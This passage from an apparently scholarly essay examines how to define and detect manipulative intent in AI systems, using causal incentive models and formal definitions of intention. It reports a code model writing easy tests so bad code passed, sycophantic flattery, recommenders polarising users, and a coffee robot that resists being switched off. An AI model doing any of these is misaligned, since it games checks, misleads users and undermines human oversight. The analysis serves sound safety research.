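A system can also produce manipulative output when it has no incentive to influence people. Language models first learn to predict text, and Carroll and colleagues note that this text includes manipulation, for instance in novels. A model that reproduces a character's guilt trip scores well because its words match the text. A reader's feelings don't affect the score, so there is no path from the output through the reader's mind to utility. Carroll and colleagues also point out that an untrained system acting at random could behave in a maximally manipulative way, though the probability is tiny.

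In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when they had asked it to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear were among the most frequent cues. In the covert-goal condition, the model could have used the cues as a means to its goal, or it could have been imitating how people in the training data tend to argue about policy.

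Incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulative behaviour. But Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice, so designers have good reason to change those incentives.

### Removing and hiding incentives

Designers can remove an incentive by changing what the system can affect or what it earns reward for. They can also hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on some part of the user.

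Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, rather than for real clicks. If that model represents the user as she was at the start, the recommender gets no extra reward for changing her opinions. The model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so designers might train it to predict how each post would do if the platform offered it alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. A user who becomes interested in politics through her friends would go on seeing little about it, because the system would still choose posts to suit her earlier interests.

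Another approach is to shorten the system's horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose training an agent only on the reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They proved that the agent then has no control incentive on later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has one on all of them. They tested the method on a model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led the model to write tests so easy that bad code could pass. With the new method, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

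This is one of the few applications of control incentives to language models (Carroll and colleagues knew of none in 2023), but it leaves much of the manipulation problem unsolved. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making a bad step look promising. The method also can't prevent flattery that is rewarded within a single reply, and the researchers cite sycophancy as one problem it doesn't solve.

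Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to block only the paths that designers object to. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no ethical ranking of them to put into a reward, or no right to enforce one. The designers choose a default action and work out how the delicate part would develop under it. They then score every action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

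In the click example, suppose opinion is delicate and the default is an apolitical post. Every user then counts as moderate, so the system shows apolitical posts. It no longer gets credit for clicks it gains by polarising people.

The result depends on the default. If the default were a political post, the irritable half of the users would count as already polarised. Political posts would then score 2.5 and apolitical posts 1, so the system would show political posts and polarise those users. It would have no incentive to polarise them, because the calculation treats their opinions as fixed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recommend taking the default from a policy that the designers trust, but the designers then face the difficult judgement of which policy to choose.

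### Changing people as a side effect

Even with a sensible default, a system without an incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate their method, path-specific objectives, with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent with the path-specific objective takes the short path. It does not use the person's position as a means, but its objective does not protect the person either.

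The same paper tests the method on simulated users who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in the users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many sides. But it notes that this could fail if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise her.

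Designers could instead reward a system for keeping people as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer just to leave out the incentive to change people, who should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or new evidence.

### Choosing the variables

All these methods need someone to decide what goes into the graph. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a graph that contains only what the platform records, such as clicks. They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read an article about national politics. The graph therefore needs a node for users' interests, which the platform never observes. Without that node, the path test can't detect an incentive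 to change those interests, even though the system and its effects are the same whichever graph is used.

Adding nodes doesn't determine how to draw the boundaries between them. Carroll and colleagues note that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate cleanly, and that an AI system may represent the world in categories that people don't use. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it has that effect. They suggest that tools for examining a model's internal workings may help find suitable variables, but describe this as speculative for language models.

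Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their path test cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that causal diagrams do not easily represent relationships that change over time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models to recurring decisions by agents that have limited memory and may not form beliefs rationally. The extended models could suit a chatbot that talks to the same person for months, but the paper's worked examples are about saving and investing money.

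### The tutor's incentive

A better graph would still not separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that learns to order maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change students' beliefs because teaching requires it, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. This system is a strong counterexample to some researchers' proposal to treat all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. The counterexample is even stronger if the student asked for help.

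In the tutor's graph, exercises affect the student's beliefs, which affect test scores, just as posts affect opinions, which affect clicks, in the recommender's graph. Treating the student's beliefs as delicate would remove the tutor's incentive to influence them, but the tutor would then choose exercises as if they had no effect on what the student learned. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the choice of what to treat as delicate "a complicated ethical decision".

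## Intention as the reason a policy was chosen

An incentive is something a system could gain by influencing people, but it may have nothing to do with why the system behaved as it did. A recommender intends to polarise a user only if it chose its posts at least partly because they would polarise him. Criminal law is a natural source for a definition of intention, because courts have long had to distinguish the results people aim for from those they merely cause.

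### What the law requires of a definition

Some acts are wrong only when people do them for a particular reason. Traders may cancel their orders, but placing an order with the intention of cancelling it, to mislead the market about supply or demand, is "spoofing". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) argues that such rules are hard to enforce against a trading program that has learned to spoof, because there is no settled definition of intent for programs. If manipulation depends on the influencer's purpose, a rule against manipulation by machines would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

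In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think existing law can accommodate a definition of intention that leaves out consciousness more easily than it seems. Courts routinely infer or impute intent, sometimes rely on a fiction, and have never treated intent as a simple report on someone's inner states. Such a definition would therefore depart less from legal practice than one might expect, although this doesn't settle which definition to use.

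Ashton's article lists twelve requirements for a definition. Ward and colleagues test their own definition against a later, shorter list of Ashton's:

1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the outcome, which rules out freak accidents.
2. The outcome has to be foreseeable but need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit his target.
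3. What counts is what the agent itself expects, even if a reasonable observer would expect something else.
4. Intent does not depend on success. A bomber whose bomb turns out to be a dud had the same intent as one whose bomb went off.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the means it needs. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.
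6. An agent can *indirectly* intend a side effect.
7. An agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

The standard example of indirect (or "oblique") intent is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends to get the money and to destroy the plane, because that is how he will get it. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. In English law this can be enough for murder. If the bomb explodes only one time in ten, the passengers will probably survive, but on Ashton's definition he still indirectly intends their deaths, because they are practically certain if his plan works.

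Indirect intention excludes outcomes that a person is trying to prevent. A father who throws his child out of a burning house may know that the fall will badly injure her, but he does not indirectly intend her injuries if his purpose is to keep her from harm.

Noggle's manipulator has to aim at a faulty state of mind, so the departure condition concerns direct intent. Ashton's 2021 definition of direct intent requires that the agent had an alternative, could observe the outcome, foresaw that its action could cause the outcome, and aimed at it. Because it is hard to tell what a program aims at, Ashton also allows the last condition to be replaced with a requirement that the agent had an alternative less likely to cause the outcome.

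This substitute seems to count far too many effects as intended. The bomber could have stayed at home, where he would have been less likely to kill the passengers, so by this test he aimed at their deaths. The difference between direct and indirect intent then disappears. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a better test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff: agents intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. The bomber would not have considered his action a failure if the passengers had somehow survived. But to apply this test to a program, we would need to know what would count as failure for the program.

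### Would the agent have done it anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, using its own probabilities for how the world works, so an engineer can use its utility function to calculate what it would have done.

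In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis gets 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and doesn't care about Sibella. He would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

Now suppose Louis gets 50 units from each death. If Rufus were certain to die, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the simple test would imply that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of outcomes that would remove Louis's reason for acting if they were all certain, and require that no smaller set inside it would do the same. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both. If he cared only about killing Rufus, the set would contain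 only Rufus's death, because making that death certain would be enough to remove his reason for acting.

The answer also depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who can choose between two jobs or stay unemployed. Either job pays $1,000, which adds 5 to his utility, and requires effort, which subtracts 1. One job would also impress his girlfriend, adding 3, and the other would please his parents, adding 2. He takes the first, for a total utility of 7. If we compare this job with unemployment, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if we compare it with the other job, which pays the same, he intends only to impress her.

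What a flattering chatbot intends would depend on what its flattery is compared with. If the alternative is giving no answer, it might intend to inform the user as well as to please her, but if the alternative is giving an honest answer, it might only intend to please her. Neither comparison is obviously wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expected the agent to do, or with what society considers the moral choice, and they accept that people may disagree about which to use.

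### Outcomes that the agent cannot influence

So far this identifies only the *variables* an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. To identify the intended outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add two conditions. The agent must consider the outcome possible, and no other possible outcome can be better for the agent. The surgeon thinks a cure is possible and prefers it to death, so he intends the cure.

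Ward and colleagues show that this addition gives the wrong answer in some cases. Their example, with invented numbers, is a video app that earns 1 when a user watches an episode and 5 when she falls asleep and the app plays all night. She falls asleep one evening in ten, whatever the app shows. On the other evenings, she always watches addictive content but watches comedy only half the time, so the app shows addictive content.

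The app intends to affect how long it plays, because if its choice of content made no difference to the playing time, comedy would be just as good for it as addictive content. Under its policy, the app will play for either one episode or all night. On the 2018 definition, it intends to play all night, because that is the better outcome for it. But that outcome depends on whether the viewer falls asleep, which the app can't influence. The definition also leaves out the single episode, even though the app showed addictive content so that she would watch one.

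A definition with these faults would be unreliable when applied to manipulation. It could imply that a system intended a user's despair that it benefited from but could not affect, and miss the mild irritation it was trying to cause.

### The definition of Ward and colleagues

Ward and colleagues also ask what would have removed the agent's reason for acting, but they ask it about particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been certain under that action. For example, a gardener waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, leaving them alone would be at least as good, so she intends to make them grow.

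The full definition concerns policies. Suppose an agent follows a policy *π* in a structural causal influence model that represents its own beliefs. It *intentionally causes* the outcome of a variable *O* in a setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*. Each variable in *Y* has its own set of settings *w*, and the settings for *O* include *e*.
2. There is a reference policy *π̂* that the agent could have followed instead, such that E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π̂*, do(*Y* = *Y*(*π*) in *w*)].
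3. The inequality would fail if we kept only some of the variables in *Y* or only some of the settings in *w*.

The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the reference policy if, in the settings in *w*, the variables in *Y* were fixed at *Y*(*π*), the values they would have had under the actual policy. In every other setting, these variables respond to the reference policy as usual. Ward and colleagues call fixing variables only in certain settings a *contextual intervention*. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the fixed values account for the actual policy's whole advantage over the reference policy.

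Condition 1 lets an agent have several reasons for acting, because *Y* can contain more than *O*. It also ties the intention to a setting. Ward and colleagues illustrate why with a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine never receives the signal, picks a direction at random and sails into the mines, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it.

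Condition 2 excludes anything that gave the agent no reason to prefer its policy. Condition 3 excludes outcomes that only accompany the agent's actual reasons, and settings in which the outcome would also have happened under the reference policy. Without condition 3, we could put every variable in the model into *Y*, the inequality would hold trivially, and the agent would count as intending everything that happened.

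### The definition applied to simple cases

Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the money at 10, lighting the fire at -1 and the loss of the car at 0. (These numbers are invented, as are those for the surgeon and the donor below. Ward and colleagues give none for this case.) Burning the garage is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were certain to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, more than the 9 from burning it, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he does not intend to destroy the car. Guaranteeing the car's destruction as well as the money would change nothing, so condition 3 excludes the car.

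A robot surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour, who has a 10% chance of surviving with the operation and no chance without it. Survival is worth 1 and death 0, so operating is worth 0.1 and not operating is worth 0. If the patient were guaranteed to survive in the settings where the operation would succeed, whether or not the robot operated, not operating would also be worth 0.1. The robot therefore intends to save the patient in those settings. Guaranteeing the patient's death in the other settings would leave the value of not operating at 0, so the robot doesn't intend the death, even though death was much more likely than survival.

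An agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. If it were certain to have beans, a policy that skipped getting them would be just as good, so it intends to get beans. For the same reason, it intends to stay switched on. It doesn't need to be given a desire for self-preservation, since it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. Similarly, a swindler who tells his victim that he is a police officer intends her to believe it, because he would have no need to lie if she already did.

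The donor is a case with several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so that giving is worth 8. If one benefit were certain anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 6, and she would still give. If two were certain, keeping it would be worth 12. Any two benefits therefore form a set that satisfies the definition, and since each benefit belongs to such a set, she intends each of them. The newsletter doesn't belong to one, because we could always remove it without affecting the inequality. (With these numbers, the set of all three benefits is larger than it needs to be. So Alice intends each benefit but does not, on a strict reading, intend all three together.)

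In an old philosophical puzzle, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues explain that "the pedestrian dies" and "the uncle dies" are the same event in reality but separate variables in Louis's model, where hitting the pedestrian does nothing to bring about his uncle's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that Louis did not intend to hit the pedestrian either, since he would have preferred not to.

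### When an agent values both the means and the end

The requirement that no smaller set would do can also exclude outcomes that an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10, so she gets 19 if she studies. If she were certain to get good grades anyway, the job would follow and she would get 20 by not studying, so the definition counts the grades as intended. But if only the job were certain, she would get 10 by not studying, and she would still study. The job can't join the grades in a larger set either, because the grades are enough by themselves. The definition therefore implies that she does not intend to get a job, which is clearly wrong.

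Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from her grades. The accomplishment is now worth 10, and the grades matter only for what they lead to. Accomplishment and job together form a set that satisfies the definition, so she intends to get the job after all.

Ward and colleagues keep the same requirement in condition 3, so the original model gives the same wrong answer on their definition. A similar problem could arise with influence. Suppose a salesman enjoys his customers' admiration for its own sake and also uses it to sell them things. In a model like the student's, he would count as intending to win their admiration but not to make the sale. This seems to be more a problem with the model than with the idea behind the definition, but anyone who applies the definition has to notice and fix it.

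What an agent intends can depend on which variables the model uses, as one version of the trolley problem shows. Someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track that loops back toward them. The trolley will hit a man on the side track, which will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

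### A recommender and its alternatives

Ward and colleagues' main example is a recommender whose users are equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. It has access to each user's preference and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch if the content matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender's reward is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | User prefers comedy | User prefers drama | Average |
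|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match the user's preference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always the wrong genre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, and take "always comedy" as the reference policy. The left side of the inequality is 1. If we fix nothing, the right side is ½, and the inequality fails. If we fix "the user watches" for users who prefer drama, the right side becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the inequality holds. Fixing the same outcome for users who prefer comedy wouldn't change the right side, because they would have watched anyway. So compared with always showing comedy, the recommender intentionally causes users who prefer drama to watch, but not users who prefer comedy.

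If the reference policy is to show everyone the wrong genre, the right side starts at 0. Fixing the outcome for one kind of user raises the right side to only 0.5, so we have to fix the outcome for both kinds. The recommender then intentionally causes all its users to watch.

But if the reference policy matches each user's preference, the right side is already 1 when we fix nothing. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality is then empty, so the recommender doesn't intend anything. Ward and colleagues' conclusion that the recommender intends users to watch depends on comparing it with a policy that does worse.

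Ward and colleagues' wording seems to improve on the 2018 definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which compares an action with the *best* alternative in the reference set. If that set contained both "match the preference" and "always comedy", the tie with the matching policy would leave the recommender with no intentions. Ward and colleagues require only that some policy in the set satisfies the conditions. On the natural reading, the comparison with comedy would still count, and the recommender would still intend for drama-preferring users to watch.

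The calculation gives the same results if the recommender matches users' preferences instead of showing them addictive content. Both policies earn 1 from every user, so they involve the same intentions relative to the same worse alternatives. This is reasonable, because a helpful recommender also tries to get people to watch, but it means that the intention to get people to watch cannot be what makes the addictive policy worse.

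### Intended outcomes are ones the agent causes

Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent never intends to bring about an outcome it believes it cannot influence. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of the outcome in its own model.

The proof starts from the assumption that the agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting. By condition 3, the inequality would fail if we removed that setting. Fixing the outcome there must therefore have changed something, which is possible only if the reference policy would have led to a different outcome, so the outcome depended on what the agent did. In the example of the sleeping user, the app plays all night under every policy. Fixing this outcome changes nothing, so the app does not intentionally cause it.

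The proof establishes more than actual causation. It shows that an outcome the agent intentionally causes would not have happened without the agent's action. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of actual causation, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Her throw is an actual cause of the bottle's breaking, even though the bottle would have broken anyway. But if she is certain that Billy would throw and hit the bottle, she doesn't intentionally cause it to break.

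This could excuse some manipulators. Suppose two salesmen work together, and each knows that the other will tell a customer the same lie if he doesn't. The customer ends up with the false belief whichever of them lies, so under the definition neither intentionally causes it. One could reply that the salesman who lies must have some other reason to do so, such as earning the commission. If he earns it only when the customer believes *him*, we should add a variable for whether the customer does, and he then intends that the customer believe him. But if the two men split the money equally and one of them happens to speak first, he doesn't intend to deceive under the definition.

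Ward and colleagues also prove that the path test for control incentives is *sound* for intention, meaning that it never misses a possible intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If no path led from the decision to the outcome, the outcome would be the same under every policy. If no path led from the outcome to utility, fixing the outcome would not affect the agent's utility. In either case, we could remove the outcome from *Y* without changing the inequality, so condition 3 rules it out.

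The test is also *complete*, meaning that every graph with such a path allows an intention. Ward and colleagues prove this by building an example for any such graph. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, so a "high" decision produces a "high" outcome and high utility, and a "low" decision produces the reverse. An agent that chooses "high" then intends every step on the path. As with control incentives, though, a path makes an intention possible but does not guarantee one.

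### Side effects, attempts and later decisions

Ward and colleagues say their definition meets all of Ashton's later requirements except the one about indirect intent. Under it, a system that knew its posts would make users miserable, but gained nothing from their misery, would not intend it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds indirect intent to two earlier formal accounts, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. The added definitions do not require knowing the agent's utility function, which would be useful when nobody knows exactly what a system is trying to maximise.

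The requirement that intent should not depend on success needs some care, because Ward and colleagues define what it is to intentionally *cause* an outcome in a given setting. In a setting where the assassin's long shot misses, he causes no death. To describe his attempt, we have to ask whether he would intentionally cause the death in some setting he considers possible. Noggle's 1996 account also concerns attempts, so anyone combining it with this definition would have to ask the same kind of question.

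The definition is also limited to a single decision. Ward and colleagues point out that this still covers a lot, because choosing a policy can count as one decision even if the policy then governs thousands of actions. They argue that it also captures commitment, since the policy settles what the agent will do later. They leave agents that make several separate decisions to future work. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) had already adapted the 2018 definition to models with several agents and decisions, but it still requires the outcome to be the best one possible, which is the requirement that gave the wrong result in the sleeping user example.

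*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) treats intention as a matter of degree. It measures the agency and "intention quotient" of agents that make a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. After a system has caused harm, the thesis uses these measures to analyse how far the system's behaviour was intentional. This could suit a long conversation better than a yes-or-no test, since a chatbot might encourage a user's dependence a little at every turn.

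*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This is easier to investigate, because designers leave documents and can answer questions, but it concerns the designers' intention rather than the model's. If developers wanted good ratings and their training produced a model that flatters users, the flattery would be unintentional at the level of design, even if the model flatters users to get good ratings.

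### Whose model of the world?

All the calculations above assume that we know how the agent thinks the world works. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who turns on a stove to heat water. We can understand her intention only if we use the same causal model she does, in which the stove heats the water. With people, we can usually assume a shared causal model, although the case of Louis and his uncle shows that this assumption can be wrong.

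Some AI systems may not have a causal model. "Model-free" reinforcement learning agents learn which actions tend to be rewarded without explicitly predicting their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that they might still have intentions, because Duff's definition requires only that an agent wants an outcome, believes its action might bring it about and acts on that belief, none of which requires planning. The paper concedes, though, that calling what such an agent has learned a "belief" may stretch the word too far.

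Several different causal models may fit the same language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it can be much harder to attribute beliefs and intentions to language models than to humans or animals. A change in context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and it may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a chatbot tells a user that a bad business plan is brilliant, it might represent the user as someone whose approval it can win, or it might be playing an enthusiastic friend. The inequality could give a different answer in each case, and the chatbot's reply would not reveal which causal model to use. Ward and colleagues accept that the causal models of real AI systems are difficult to examine, so they also propose a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour.

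## Intention inferred from behavior

Ward and colleagues propose testing whether an AI system intends an outcome by making that outcome certain and seeing whether the system changes its policy. Similarly, an aunt who suspects that her nephew visits only for the money she gives him could test this without knowing what he is thinking, by sending the money in advance and seeing whether he still comes.

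### The policy oracle

A *policy oracle* describes how a system would adapt: it is a function that takes a causal model and returns the policy the system would follow in it. For the nephew, one model would represent the world as it is, and another would represent a world in which the money has already arrived. Neither model has to include a utility variable, so an observer doesn't need to know what the system is trying to maximise.

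Let Γ be the policy oracle, *M* the model of the world as it is, and *π* = Γ(*M*) the system's actual policy. As with subjective intention, we choose a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of settings for each variable. Let *M′* be a copy of the model in which these variables, in these settings, keep the values they would have had under *π*, whatever the system does. The system *behaviourally intends* to cause the outcome of *O* in a setting *e* if three conditions hold:

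1. The settings chosen for *O* include *e*.
2. Γ(*M′*) ≠ Γ(*M*), which means that the system changes its policy.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings would have changed it.

The second condition replaces the comparison of expected utilities in the subjective definition. Suppose Bob burned down his garage either for the insurance money or to destroy Alice's car. To learn which, an observer would only have to see which outcome stops him from lighting the fire when it is guaranteed anyway.

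Ward and colleagues accept that, under the definition, a very broad range of systems may count as having intentions, since many things adapt when their circumstances change. They think the definition suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational, utility-maximising agent.

### When the two definitions agree

They prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two assumptions:

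1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that under every intervention it adopts a policy that maximises its expected utility.
2. The agent follows *π* instead of a reference policy *π̂* only if *π* earns it strictly more.

The first half of the proof starts with an agent that switches from *π* to *π̂* when certain outcomes are fixed at the values *π* would have produced. This doesn't change the value of *π*. Since the agent is optimal, it switches only if *π̂* is now worth at least as much as *π*, which is the inequality that defines subjective intention.

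Now suppose that the inequality holds. If *π̂* is worth strictly more than *π* once the outcomes are fixed, an optimal agent must abandon *π*. If they are worth the same, an optimal agent could follow either, but under the second assumption it chooses *π̂*.

That second assumption matters because ties are common. The recommender that shows everyone addictive content earns 1 whenever a user watches. If all users were certain to watch anything, every policy would earn 1, and the recommender could keep showing addictive content without losing reward. An observer would then see no change and conclude that it had never intended to make users watch. The assumption is reasonable for a gardener, who would rather not carry a watering can for nothing, but less so for software that can show one video as easily as another. An experimenter could get around this by adding a small penalty for the suspect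 action.

The first assumption is also demanding, because no real system responds perfectly to every possible change. Even with a correct model of the world, an observer learns what the agent intends only if the agent's own model is roughly correct too.

### A means that the test misses

Even when both assumptions hold, the test can give a surprising answer. In the click example, always showing political posts earns an average of 2.5 clicks, and irritable users who see them become polarised. Suppose the irritable users were certain to become polarised whatever they saw. Political posts would still earn 2.5 clicks, while apolitical posts would earn an average of 1, with 0 from the polarised half and 2 from the calm half. The recommender would keep showing political posts, so by this test it does not intend to polarise anyone.

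If the irritable users' four clicks were certain instead, apolitical posts would average 3 and the recommender would switch to them, so it intends to get the clicks. Three of those four clicks come through polarisation, so polarisation seems to be its means of getting them. But making polarisation certain gives the recommender more reason to show political posts, because a polarised user is valuable only if it keeps showing them. The subjective definition also does not count polarisation as intended, which suggests that the fault lies in the idea the two definitions share.

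The test should work better on the simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained, which gave up clicks early in a session to polarise users. If users were certain to become polarised anyway, the recommender could skip that phase. The test is therefore more likely to detect a chatbot that builds a user's trust to exploit it later than one that benefits from flattery within the same reply.

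### Which system adapts?

The policy oracle draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse had learned this, it would go left.

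For the test of intention to work, the mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from those made afterwards, and the test needs the first kind. If the nephew hasn't heard that the money has arrived, he will visit as usual, and his aunt will learn nothing about his intention.

This creates a difficulty for systems that stop learning. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by this definition, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally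 not the fixed policy it produces.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* more readily ascribes intentions to a fixed policy. A trained model-free agent looks up what to do in its current situation, which the paper compares to human habit. Philosophers of action have argued that people can act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. If so, a system could keep an intention it acquired in training even though it can no longer adapt, and a test for adaptation would miss it.

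For the flattering version of ChatGPT, the answer could depend on whether the definition is applied to the training process or to the finished model. If users had been certain to give a thumbs-up to anything the model wrote, that part of the training reward would no longer have favoured flattery, so the training process as a whole plausibly satisfies the definition for an intention to win approval. Whether the finished model does depends on how it would respond in a conversation where it already had the user's approval. The training process and the model are hard to separate in practice because, as *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes, developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback.

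Kenton and colleagues also show how to separate means from ends by experiment. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, so position matters to it only as a means. A researcher could also make a simulated user's approval independent of what she believes. If the system then stopped adapting to whatever affects her beliefs, it would have been influencing them only to win approval.

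### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player tries to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, did not head for the end in the same situation.

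Under the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin. This is useful because both agents collect the coin in normal levels, so an observer who watched only those levels could not tell their aims apart. The conclusion about the first agent is less certain. Getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy, but it could have been one of several reasons, and Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

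Although the second agent's route changed, it is also debatable whether its policy did. A policy is a rule for everything the agent might observe, and "go to the coin wherever it is" covers both situations.

Ward and colleagues then test GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, by adding a sentence to a prompt and comparing the replies. In one prompt, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 advises him to chew an aspirin if he isn't allergic. They take this change in advice, once medical help was certain, as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

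In another test, GPT-4 is instructed to make the user say "banana" once. The user asks what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agrees and stops hinting, but if he has suggested an apple, it keeps steering him towards bananas. GPT-4 therefore intended to make him say "banana" and did not intend to make him say "apple".

In a harder version, the researchers tell GPT-4 that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and ask it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 writes that it needs to get "monkey" first, hints at a fruit that monkeys like, and moves on to "banana" once the user says "monkey". This suggests that it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana". But the user said "monkey" in response to GPT-4's hint, so this is a weaker test than one in which the researchers supply the word.

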